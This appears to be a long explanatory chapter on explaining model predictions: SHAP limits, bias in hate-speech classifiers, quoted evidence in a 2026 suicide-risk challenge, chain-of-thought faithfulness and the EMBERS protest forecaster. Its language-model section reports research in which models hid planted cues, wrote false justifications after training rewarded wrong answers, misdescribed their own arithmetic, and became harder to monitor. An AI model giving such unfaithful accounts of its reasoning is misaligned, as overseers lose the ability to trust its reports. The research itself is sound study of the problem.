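| 0 (baseline) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 (the user) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

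Because there is only one input, a complete method must give it the whole difference, +0.40, in both models. But if the user wrote slightly more at night, her score would rise in the first model and fall in the second, and nobody could tell which from the attribution. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up the effects of many inputs.

The theorem assumes that the inputs can vary continuously and that the possible models are varied enough to include such pairs. Neural networks easily meet the second condition. The theorem shows that SHAP can mislead people, not that it does so for most networks, but someone who has only the attributions cannot tell whether theirs are misleading. This affects common uses of attributions, such as checking whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature or advising a person on what to change to get a better result.

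The result does not apply to some tasks. In a linear model, an input has the same effect per unit everywhere, so its attribution shows what a change would do. In any smooth model, the gradient at the actual input gives the effect of an extremely small change. People who can run the model repeatedly can also test the change they are interested in. In the example, one more run with a share of 0.6 distinguishes the two models. Deleting a whole message is not a continuous change, so the theorem does not apply directly to the example with A, B and C, but running the model again without the message still tests the effect of deleting it.

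### Explanations and bias in hate-speech classifiers

How much these faults matter depends on what people use the explanations for. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied three uses of explanations in programs that detect hate speech. Such a program may rate a comment as toxic partly because it mentions a certain group. The researchers applied 16 variants of attribution methods to five language models, using two collections of online comments.

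To measure bias in a single prediction, they replaced the words for one group with words for another, such as "black" with "white", and recorded how much the model's probability changed. They then compared this change with the largest absolute attribution that an explanation gave to a word for a group.

Wang and colleagues first tested whether explanations can reveal biased predictions, and found that they can. They divided 4,000 predictions by one model, Qwen3-4B, into two halves by the size of the attributions to group words. Replacing those words changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with larger attributions and 0.09 points in the other. Attribution size also detected bias better than two language models that the researchers asked to judge the predictions.

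The best methods were occlusion, which deletes a word and measures the change in the score, and gradient methods that measure only the strength of a word's influence. Variants that also had to get the direction of that influence right did considerably worse. Occlusion's success is not very surprising, since deleting a group word is almost the same as replacing it. An auditor who already has a list of such words could replace them and measure the bias directly.

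The researchers also found that explanations were not a reliable way to choose the fairest of several models. They ranked versions of the models that had been trained or prompted differently by their average attributions to group words in up to 500 comments, then compared the rankings with the bias measured on other comments. No explanation method consistently did as well as measuring the bias directly in the first set of comments, which also often takes less computing. Wang and colleagues suggest that steps taken to reduce bias also change the attributions, so attributions from different models are not comparable.

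Finally, they asked whether explanations can help to train a fairer model. They added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = error on the task + α × average attribution to group words

The larger α is, the more strongly training discourages the model from using these words. With this penalty, groups differed less in the share of toxic comments that the models missed, whether the bias concerned race, gender or religion, and accuracy mostly held up. Other measures of bias improved only in some cases. An earlier study had found that such penalties could make a model less fair. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to having considered fairness when choosing α, while the earlier researchers considered only accuracy.

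By penalizing attributions during training, a developer can build a model whose explanations look harmless while its predictions remain biased. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated their first test on the models they had trained with the penalty. Occlusion and most of the gradient methods that ignore direction still revealed biased predictions. Explanations based on attention became much less informative, especially if the penalty had also used attention. An auditor should therefore not rely on the method that the developer used in training.

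All these tests need a list of words that name groups. They would have been little help in deciding whether Predictim's software had treated the Black babysitter unfairly, because the ways of speaking that concerned Kristian Lum can appear in a post without any such words.

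## Quoted evidence in the 2026 challenge on explaining suicide risk

A quotation is easier to check than an attribution, because anyone who has the post can see whether the words are there and what surrounds them, while checking an attribution requires running the model again. In a 2026 challenge, 53 teams built programs that rate the suicide risk expressed in a Reddit post and support the rating with evidence phrases copied from the post. Researchers at two Hong Kong universities organised the challenge for the IEEE BigData conference.

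### Three answers for each post

The organisers wanted evidence because clinicians can do little with a risk level alone. Li, Wang and colleagues write in *The 3rd IEEE BigData Challenge Cup* that clinicians look for specific signs of danger, such as earlier self-harm, and of protection, such as family support. Programs in the challenge therefore had to give a risk level, the phrases that support it, and whichever of 24 factors apply to the writer. Nineteen of the factors raise the risk, such as hopelessness, and five lower it, such as a sense of responsibility for others.

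The posts come from r/SuicideWatch, a forum for people with suicidal thoughts. The teams received 1,635 posts by 153 users, with labels from trained annotators. A public leaderboard ranked the programs on another 378 posts by 36 users, whose labels the organisers kept secret. Shelat, Salvi and colleagues, whose entry came third on that leaderboard, counted how many of the labelled posts at each risk level had evidence phrases (*Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, 2026).

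| Level | What the post expresses | Posts | With phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Possible risk factors, but no suicidal thoughts of the writer's own | 611 | 23 |
| Ideation | Suicidal thoughts without a plan or act | 519 | 519 |
| Behavior | A plan, preparation or self-harm | 391 | 391 |
| Attempt | A recent or past suicide attempt by the writer | 114 | 114 |

These levels describe what a post expresses when the user writes it. "Attempt" means that the writer reports a past suicide attempt, and the labels don't show what happened to any user afterwards. Like Facebook's software, the programs therefore learn to reproduce people's judgements of posts, not to predict who later comes to harm. *Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media* (2025), the paper behind the dataset, criticises this kind of assessment as reactive and argues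 for forecasting the risk level of a user's later post.

The overall score is

S = 0.4 × F_risk + 0.3 × F_phrase + 0.3 × F_factor

where each F is a version of F1, the measure that combines precision and recall. For the risk level, common levels count for more than rare ones. For the factors, all 24 count equally, although hopelessness applies to 745 posts and problems related to sexual orientation to only eight. A phrase is correct if it contains the annotators' phrase or lies within it, provided that it is no more than three times as long. If the annotators marked nothing in a post, a program gets full marks for quoting nothing. A program that never quoted anything would therefore score 0.36 for evidence on the labelled posts.

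Shelat and colleagues scored 0.8203 for risk, 0.7953 for phrases and 0.7045 for factors, which gives 0.7781 overall. The leading entry had 0.7951.

The challenge's forerunner was a 2024 competition at CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology. According to *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024), the programs were given a Reddit user's risk level and had to find the text that supported it. One entrant, Blanco-Cuaresma, used a formal grammar to restrict a language model to words from the user's post in their original order (*Psychological Assessments with Large Language Models*, 2024). People had set the risk levels, so nobody could mistake the quotations for a program's reasons for choosing them. That mistake became easy in 2026, when the programs set the levels as well.

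### Separate models for the level and the phrases

*Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (Feng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York that used two sizes of an existing language model, with 32 and 72 billion weights. The team left those weights unchanged and trained small sets of additional weights, called adapters. They divided the labelled posts into five parts, keeping each user's posts together, and trained each adapter on four of the parts.

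Ten adapted models, five of each size, set the risk level. Each one reads the post followed by the words "Risk level:" and gives a probability for each of the four levels. The system averages these probabilities across the models and chooses the level with the highest average. Five other adapted models produce the evidence by copying the shortest passages that justify the level. The system keeps a phrase if at least two of the five produce it. Feng and colleagues chose this rule because it gave about the right number of phrases per post, 1.15 on average, whereas keeping every phrase gave 1.52.

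*Beyond Risk Prediction* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry from the Daiichi Institute of Technology in Tokyo, which uses smaller models. The system predicts the risk level of most posts by averaging three copies of a classifier that differ only in their random starting point. A version that can read more text handles the longest posts. To find evidence, the system collects passages around words associated with suicide, and a separate classifier decides which of them to quote. If the predicted level is Indicator, a rule then deletes all the selected passages.

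| Score on labelled posts kept out of training | Weill Cornell | Daiichi Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level | 0.8395 | 0.8088 |
| Evidence phrases | 0.7874 | 0.7605 |
| Factors | 0.7000 | 0.5562 |

The phrase scores are not comparable. The Weill Cornell figure is for single adapted models, without the two-out-of-five rule. Hu and colleagues used their own measure and first removed the 23 Indicator posts that had evidence phrases. Those are the posts on which their deletion rule gives the wrong answer even when the risk level is right. The Weill Cornell system scored 0.7738 overall on the leaderboard.

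Feng and colleagues also trained a much smaller classifier, MentalRoBERTa, which scored 0.7636 for the risk level. Single adapted language models scored between 0.82 and 0.83, and averaging models of two sizes raised this to 0.8395. Averaging helped because the two sizes made different mistakes. On the 158 posts where they disagreed, each got fewer than half right, while their average got 60 per cent right. But averaging also makes the predicted risk level harder to explain, since an explanation of one model's prediction may not fit the others. Using the smaller classifier instead would lower the score by about 0.076, and its predictions would still need explaining because it is also a neural network.

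The Daiichi Institute's deletion rule keeps the level and the phrases consistent, but it can hide evidence of a mistake. In tests, the risk models wrongly put 37 posts at the lowest level. A reviewer would see no phrases for these posts, even if the phrase classifier had found a passage showing that the level was too low. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. The scoring encourages such a rule because 588 of the 611 Indicator posts have no phrases. Shelat and colleagues also use this rule and say it gains far more on those 588 posts than it loses on the other 23.

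### The right phrase for the wrong reason

The phrase score measures agreement with human annotators, so it tests plausibility, not faithfulness. Suppose the Weill Cornell system quotes a sentence that mentions a plan. The phrase score would be the same whether the ten models that set the level relied on that sentence, on the length of the post, or on a harmless expression that happened to be common in the posts labelled Behavior.

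Shelat and colleagues gave every risk model they trained both the post and a marker showing its position in the sequence of the author's posts. They took this marker from an earlier system and never tested its effect. If a post's position raised its risk level, the program would still support that level with words from the post, and no quotation could reveal the marker's influence.

The level may also determine the phrases, instead of the other way round. The annotators chose a level first and then marked words to support it. Similarly, Shelat and colleagues give the predicted level to the seven models that look for phrases, so these models look for different words if the level changes. When the level is wrong, they may look for phrases that support the wrong level. One exception is a set of three hand-written rules that use only the quoted phrases and can raise the level. These rules changed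 the level of eight posts, correcting seven and making one worse, and for those posts the quoted phrases were part of the reason for the final level.

In *Beyond Final-Token Classification*, Li, Li and Gao (2026) describe a program that selects phrases from a list of passages in the post, so it cannot invent a quotation. But their risk model reads the full post, so the selected phrases may not be what led to its prediction. They therefore claim "verbatim grounding, not causal faithfulness".

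### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two of the tests that researchers use on attributions, removing the top-ranked text and keeping only that text, can also show whether quoted phrases influenced the level. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of benchmarks for programs that quote text in support of their outputs, define them as

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

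where x is the post, r the quoted phrases, and m the model's probability for the level it originally chose. Comprehensiveness is high if the model loses confidence without the phrases. Sufficiency is confusingly named, because a low value is the good result: it means that the phrases alone produce nearly the same probability as the whole post.

Suppose the model gives the level Behavior a probability of 0.80 for the full post, 0.75 without the phrases and 0.30 for the phrases alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05, and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. Both results are bad, because removing the phrases barely lowers the probability and the phrases alone are not enough for the model to predict Behavior. Most of the model's confidence must have come from the rest of the post.

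The two tests are more informative together than separately, as other invented results for the same post show.

| Without the phrases | Phrases alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.02 | The model relied on the phrases |
| 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.02 | The phrases are enough, but so is the rest of the post |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | The phrases matter only in combination with the rest |
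| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.50 | The model relied mainly on other text |

The second row could describe a post that expresses the same thought twice, like the two interchangeable messages about sleepless nights.

DeYoung and colleagues' results confirm that the words people consider important can differ from those that influence the model. They compared several ways of ranking the words in film reviews by importance. For each ranking, they measured how well it matched the words that people had marked. They then deleted increasing shares of the top-ranked words, or kept only those words, and averaged the effects on the model's predictions.

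| Ranking method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME's ranking of words matched human judgments hardly better than a random order did, but deleting the words it ranked highest affected the model most. LIME would have come last of the three methods in a contest that scored only agreement with people.

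### How deletion can mislead

A deletion test can give a bad result for reasons unrelated to the phrases. Half of the posts in the challenge have 38 words or fewer, so removing a 12-word phrase can leave a disconnected fragment. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) warns that a model may then react to the unfamiliar text rather than to the missing information, the same problem that artificial message histories cause for SHAP. The same could happen when the model is given a short phrase on its own.

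One remedy is to train a new model on shortened texts so that they are no longer unusual. But as *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out, the result no longer applies to the model in use. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposes a test that blanks out only some of the numbers in each word's vector, and more of them for more important words. This requires an importance score for every word, which a quotation doesn't provide because each word is either in it or not.

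A simpler precaution is to delete random passages of the same length for comparison. In the film reviews, deleting randomly ranked words lowered the probability by 0.058 on average. If deleting random passages had a similar effect on the example post, the drop of 0.05 would not be evidence that the phrases mattered.

None of the four 2026 papers discussed here reports either test. Li, Li and Gao mention both measures, but only when describing earlier research. The tests earn no points in the challenge, which is a more likely reason for their absence than the computation they require. Testing all 378 leaderboard posts with the Weill Cornell system would take 7,560 runs, because each of its ten models would have to process two altered versions of every post. Just one of those models processed about 7,800 examples during training.

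Developers could also avoid the problem by letting the risk model read only the selected phrases. DeYoung and colleagues regard such systems as inherently faithful because developers know which text the prediction came from. However, this approach can reduce accuracy if the selected text leaves out something important, and it does not explain why the first model selected those phrases.

### Checking a quotation against the post

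Quoted evidence is useful to a reviewer deciding whether someone needs help, even if it may not show what influenced the network's forecast. The reviewer mainly needs to know whether the post really describes a plan, and the reasons for the forecast are secondary. A quotation lets them find the relevant sentence in seconds and read it in context. If it is a song lyric, like the ones that led the police to a woman's New York hotel, they can take that into account whether or not the lyric raised the score. A free-text reason written by a model would be harder to check, because it can contain claims that appear nowhere in the post.

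Some evidence suggests that this saves time. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CST*, tested a tool that shows moderators selected messages from online discussions, grouped by subject and linked to their place in the original thread. Reviewers needed at least 27 per cent less time than with a reference display, and at least 94 per cent of their decisions were correct. The study concerned harmful messages such as insults and scams, not suicide risk, and grouping the messages may account for part of the time saved.

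A quotation is less useful to an engineer who wants to know why the model fails on certain posts, or to a user who wants to contest how the program reached its rating. The quotations also support only the risk level, not the listed factors. Shelat and colleagues found that the phrases quoted for the level cannot serve as evidence for the factors. A model they trained to recognise the factors from the annotators' phrases alone scored 0.1897, and one trained on random passages of the same length scored 0.1900. A reviewer who reads that a post shows hopelessness therefore has to search the whole post for the basis of that claim.

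Shelat and colleagues also warn that reviewers may stop checking when a tool appears to explain its output. If a post has a quotation, reviewers can guard against this by reading the rest of the post, which usually takes less than a minute. Posts without quotations are a greater risk, because a reviewer who opened only posts with quoted evidence would miss the 37 that the Daiichi Institute's models wrongly put at the lowest risk level.

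## Reasons that language models give for their own predictions

A language model can write its reasons along with its forecast, which seems to make separate explanation methods unnecessary. For example, it might rate a babysitter a low risk based on her posts and add that her harshest remarks are jokes about herself. Anyone can understand that explanation, unlike a list of SHAP values. Written reasons can also explain why a remark is probably ironic or how two posts are connected, which an evidence phrase cannot do.

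The model's explanation may still not describe what produced the rating. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, each time calculating which continuation is likely given all the text so far, including its own output. It learns to write explanations largely from those that people have written, and this training does not compare the model's explanations with its calculations.

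Reasons that a language model writes after its rating cannot have influenced the rating, but reasons it writes first, known as a chain of thought, can, because the model processes them before it produces the rating. Even then, the rating may not depend on them. In earlier experiments, researchers cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the amount of change varied substantially from task to task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models continued to write reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

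### Planting a cue

To test whether a model's stated reasons omit something important, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced its answer, so they add an influence themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to an option it didn't choose. If the model switches to that option, the cue very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the stated reasons mention it. If the reasons mention the cue for 50 of 200 switched answers, the mention rate is 25 per cent.

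Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, the cues included patterns in the position of the right answer and suggestions attributed to an authority. These cues shifted the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied the test to models trained to write long chains of thought. The six kinds of cue included a user's opinion, a visual pattern and an answer supposedly obtained by unethical means. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. The chains that left out the cue were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more complete.

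In another Anthropic experiment, researchers rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that matched the cues. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers, as the Brazilian magazine Exame reports in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). According to Young, the models mentioned the cues less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the test with the same six kinds of cue on 12 models with publicly available weights. The models answered 498 questions with and without cues, in 41,832 runs. The cue changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29 per cent of those that contained one. The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 39.7 per cent of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest share, and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's training method and family predicted this share better than its size did.

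The rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as acknowledgement. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. This uncertainty is large but much smaller than the difference between the best and worst models.

Using a keyword search, Young found signs that models acknowledged the cue in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. A keyword can appear without any admission that the cue changed the answer, so the first figure may be too high. Still, a company that shows customers only the final answer may be withholding the more informative part of the output.

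Explanations that models wrote after answering did even worse in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026). A sentence stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option raised the share of answers with that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the researchers asked the models to explain their answers, at most 1.8 per cent of the explanations from each of three models attributed the answer to the expert, compared with 6.4 per cent from the fourth.

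These tests used exam-style questions, so the rates may differ for forecasts made from posts. But similar cues can easily get into the input for such forecasts. Suppose a moderator's file on a user includes a note that a colleague considers the user at high risk. A language model given the whole file might copy this rating and then justify it using only quotations from the posts. The moderator would then mistake the colleague's opinion for an independent assessment.

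### Cues that need no working out

An explanation that leaves out a cue can still be true. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the planted-cue test passed other measures of faithfulness. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava argue that a cue can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For example, a cue pointing to option B might lead a model to write arguments for B, and these arguments might produce the answer. The chain of thought would then describe the last part of the process, but the affected person would still want to know why the model argued for B.

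Chains of thought are more informative when the model needs them to reach its answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares simple cues with complex ones, which a model has to work out before using them. All 11 models sometimes used simple cues without mentioning them. This was rare with complex cues, except in Qwen3.5-122B.

Rating a post is probably closer to the simple case, since Weill Cornell's models in the 2026 challenge did it well without writing any reasoning. A model that can do this does not need the reasons it writes to reach its rating. The range of such tasks seems to be growing, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

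### How a model added 36 and 59

Planted cues can reveal that an explanation is incomplete, but researchers have to examine the network's internal activity to find out how the model reached its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked it for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got this result, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

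Researchers found two calculations running in parallel inside the network. One estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together these determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

Single units are hard to label, so the researchers traced the calculations using a substitute network. They trained it to approximately reproduce the original model's calculations with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, only a few of which are active at any time. They labelled a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. For addition, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as points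 spaced ten apart in each direction.

They then calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer, and discarded the weak connections. This left a diagram of the main routes from the question to the answer. Because the diagram described the substitute network, they still had to test it on the original network by changing features there and observing the output.

In one of these tests, the model had to complete a citation of the journal *Polymer* by predicting the year in which volume 36 appeared, which is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. The "6 plus 9" feature was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the "9 plus 9" feature, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the original model uses the feature to calculate last digits.

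Lindsey and colleagues attribute the model's false account of its addition to the way it was trained. The model learned to add as training adjusted its weights until its answers were right. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and nothing forced those explanations to match how it adds.

A model's stated reason can also match its internal computation. In another example, the researchers described a pregnant patient's symptoms and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances and wrote that the case looked like pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question did not mention pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active before the model wrote the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a different disease, so the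 stated reason named something that did influence the original answer. This explanation and the false one sound equally convincing, and only the internal tests distinguish them.

Such tests are not yet a practical way to check most explanations. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful diagrams captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it does not explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. A forecast from months of posts would be much harder to trace than a sum of two numbers.

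### Putting attributions into words

A company can calculate SHAP values for a forecast and have a language model describe them in plain words, instead of asking a model to explain itself. The text is easy to check against the values. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, made this comparison for loans, promotions, school performance and admission to law school.

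For each of these, the researchers trained a random forest to make forecasts and selected 100 people with unfavourable results. They gave five language models each person's data, the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, and the corresponding figures for people with favourable results. Each language model then wrote an explanation for the person. The researchers measured how often the explanations gave the correct value for an input, direction of its influence and order of importance.

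| Language model | Value | Direction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The two smallest models misstated whether an input had counted for or against the person for about a quarter or more of the inputs. In 86 per cent of all errors of this kind, the text gave something that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. For example, some students who had never failed a class read that their record showed past challenges. A person who believed such a statement might try to change what had helped them.

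The errors affected some groups more than others. In the data on promotions, having one to five years of work experience always improved the forecast, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. A larger share of women than men had this much experience (53 against 26 per cent). As a result, the model's explanations were right about whether the most important input improved or worsened the forecast for only 37 per cent of women, compared with 70 per cent of men.

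To find out whether a difference came from a person's group or from the rest of the data, the researchers wrote each explanation in three versions, telling the language model the person's real group, withholding it, or replacing it with another. When they relabelled young employees as older, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the most important input fell only from 34 to 32 per cent. For employees who really were older, it was 67 per cent. The model had therefore made the same mistake about everyone with little experience, and young employees were more likely to have little experience.

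Other differences came from the group label. In 38 per cent of its explanations for non-white law school applicants and 12 per cent of those for white applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added that race and gender had played no part in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, their figure fell to 10 per cent. The statement was true, but it used up part of the 250 words allowed. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7 per cent of the less important inputs when the model was given their race, and 28 per cent when it was not. GPT-4.1 also used a less positive tone for boys than for girls, and relabelling the girls as boys removed the difference.

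Withholding the group label mostly removed the differences in coverage and tone, but not the differences in accuracy. The two most accurate models showed no significant differences in accuracy between groups. Only these two models had no significant differences of any kind, and only when the label was withheld, although the study could have missed small differences. A company that uses a cheap model, or runs a small one itself to keep personal data private, may therefore give less reliable explanations.

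Van den Bulck and colleagues assumed that the SHAP values were correct and did not test them against the random forest. If the SHAP values were misleading, an explanation that scored 100 per cent would still mislead people.

### Masking words in the prompt

Another way to explain a language model's output is to change the input and run the model again. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) look for the smallest set of words in a prompt that gives the output a certain property. A separate classifier must be able to detect this property, which could be a political leaning, for example. Since a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, they run each prompt several times and count how often the property appears.

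In one example, two models each wrote ten news stories for a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate. The classifier rated eight of each model's stories as right-leaning. The program then replaced one word of the headline at a time with underscores and had the model write ten new stories for each altered headline. If fewer than five of the new stories were right-leaning, the program reported the replaced word as an explanation. If no single word is enough, the program tries combinations.

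For LLaMA, hiding "RFK" reduced the count to 3. For OLMo, hiding "Trump" reduced it to 0, and hiding "to" reduced it to 1. Few people would expect the word "to" to matter, and a model's explanation of its own prediction would be unlikely to mention it.

Ten runs is a small sample, so some of the reported words may have no effect. Suppose a headline leads to right-leaning stories 60 per cent of the time, and hiding a certain word doesn't change that rate. There would still be about a one in six chance that fewer than five of ten stories lean right, and the word would then be reported by mistake. If the headline had ten such words, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 84 per cent. If the headline led to right-leaning stories 80 per cent of the time, that chance would be about 6 per cent.

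The words that stood out across many headlines did affect OLMo's stories. Goethals and colleagues took the top 20 words and chose 100 new headlines that contained many of them. Of the stories OLMo wrote for these, 49.8 per cent were right-leaning, compared with 38.3 per cent for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms lowered the figure to 31.4 per cent. This suggests that the words themselves had an effect, because synonyms such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu" leave the topic the same.

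Longer texts make the search slower. For story prompts, the program hid whole sentences, and an explanation contained 2.2 of them on average. A user history of 20 messages has 190 possible pairs, so trying each pair ten times takes 1,900 runs.

Testing a reason that the model has already stated takes much less work than searching for one. *Position* (2026) describes a check in which researchers change the factor described as decisive in a chain of thought and see whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If a model's stated reason for a sitter's poor rating is one retweet, an auditor can remove the retweet and run the model ten more times. If the rating stays the same, the retweet was not decisive, though another post may have been enough to produce the same rating.

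### Checking the claims in a stated reason

Even when nobody can rerun the model, the reasons it gives may include claims that people can check against the posts. Suppose a model gives this reason for rating a sitter a high risk: "She insulted two former employers in March, and her tone has become more hostile since then." A parent can check whether the two insults exist, whether they were jokes, and whether the sitter was quoting someone else. The change in tone is more a matter of judgement, but the parent can still compare earlier posts with later ones. The sitter can respond to both claims, which she could not do with a rating of 4 alone.

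As with quoted evidence, real and serious insults may justify concern regardless of what produced the rating. If the insults do not exist, the parent has good reason to disregard the explanation and distrust the rating.

A moderator cannot tell from the posts alone whether the model's explanation leaves out an influence, such as a colleague's note in the file. The moderator can keep the note from influencing the model by removing it before running the model.

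## Protest forecasts that can be traced to their sources, and the case for interpretable models

A moderator can remove a misleading note from a model's input only if someone knows it is there. EMBERS, a system that forecast protests in ten Latin American countries, could produce an audit trail for any of its warnings, and most of its models were simple enough for a person to follow. It is therefore a good test of the view that important decisions should rely on interpretable models, and of the opposing view that thorough testing can justify using a model nobody understands.

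Universities and companies together developed EMBERS for IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, and it began issuing warnings in November 2012. In *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*, Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014) describe how it collected tweets, news, blogs, exchange rates and other public data, and emailed about 40 warnings a day without human review. Each warning gave a date, a city, the group expected to protest, its reason and a probability.

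### Five models

Software first reduced the words in the texts to their basic forms, identified the place each text was about, and converted expressions such as "tomorrow" into calendar dates. Five models then used different methods to detect signs of protest.

The planned-protest model searched for advance announcements of protests. In *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators*, Muthiah, Huang and colleagues (2016) examined the background of 288 protests and found such announcements for 225. Their model used 112 phrases for news and blogs and 156 for tweets. The team started with a few phrases, used software to find similar ones, and had an expert review the list. Each phrase is a flexible rule. For example, "plan protest" allows a gap of fewer than four words, so it matches "The students are planning a couple big protests tomorrow".

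The same sentence also had to mention a future date, and a tweet needed at least 20 retweets. If an article named several places, the model used weighted rules to choose between them. For one article about a student march in Venezuela, it assigned a confidence of 0.42 to Caracas and 0.26 to Baruta, whose mayor the article quoted. Anyone can check a warning from this model by reading the announcement it is based on.

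The volume-based model used daily counts instead of single texts. Its inputs included the frequency of 614 words and 192 phrases related to protest, exchange rates, and the number of people using Tor, a network that hides its users' identity. A logistic regression turned a weighted sum of these inputs into a probability, with the same formula as the last layer of a neural network. To keep the sum short, the developers used LASSO, which chooses the weights β that minimise

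prediction error + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β_k|)

The penalty makes many weights exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer inputs in the sum. An analyst can read the remaining inputs as a list. But when two words usually appear together, LASSO may keep one and drop the other, so a weight of zero doesn't prove that a word is irrelevant.

A fixed list of words misses new grievances, so another model, dynamic query expansion, built its own list. It started with a few words such as "protest", collected tweets that contained them, and added other words typical of those tweets. It repeated this until the list stopped changing, usually after three to five rounds, and then searched for clusters of matching tweets in one area. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports that in 2014 the model traced a series of protests in Venezuela to a shortage of toilet paper.

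In *Forecasting Social Unrest Using Activity Cascades*, Cadena, Korkmaz and colleagues (2015) tested a model that forecast protests in Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela from how topics spread on Twitter. If someone tweeted about a topic and a follower did so soon afterwards, the model counted both tweets as part of one cascade, which the follower's own followers could extend. A regression used the size and duration of the cascades to estimate the chance of a protest the next day. A cascade doesn't prove that one user influenced another, since both may have reacted to the same news.

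The baseline model did not use posts. If protests with the same place, reason, group and weekday had occurred at least twice in three months, the model forecast another one two weeks ahead. This works for regular events such as the weekly protests by mothers of people who disappeared under the dictatorships in Chile and Argentina.

### How merging changed the warnings

The models often produced overlapping warnings, so another program merged them. It discarded duplicates and filled in missing details with the most common ones from past protests. If a warning combined a place, a reason and a group that rarely occurred together, the program could replace the city with a nearby one whose past protests fit the warning better. It could also suppress warnings likely to be poor, and one version used a random forest to estimate their quality. With stricter suppression, analysts got better warnings,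 but the system missed more protests.

Merging made the system harder to explain than its separate models. A warning could name a city that did not appear in any of its sources, and an analyst who read only those sources would think the software had misread them. It is also hard to say why a random forest suppressed a particular warning.

### The audit trail and the written summary

The developers archived all the data and recorded the processing steps. On a web dashboard, analysts could select a warning, see which model and later steps had produced it, and open the source texts with the relevant passages highlighted.

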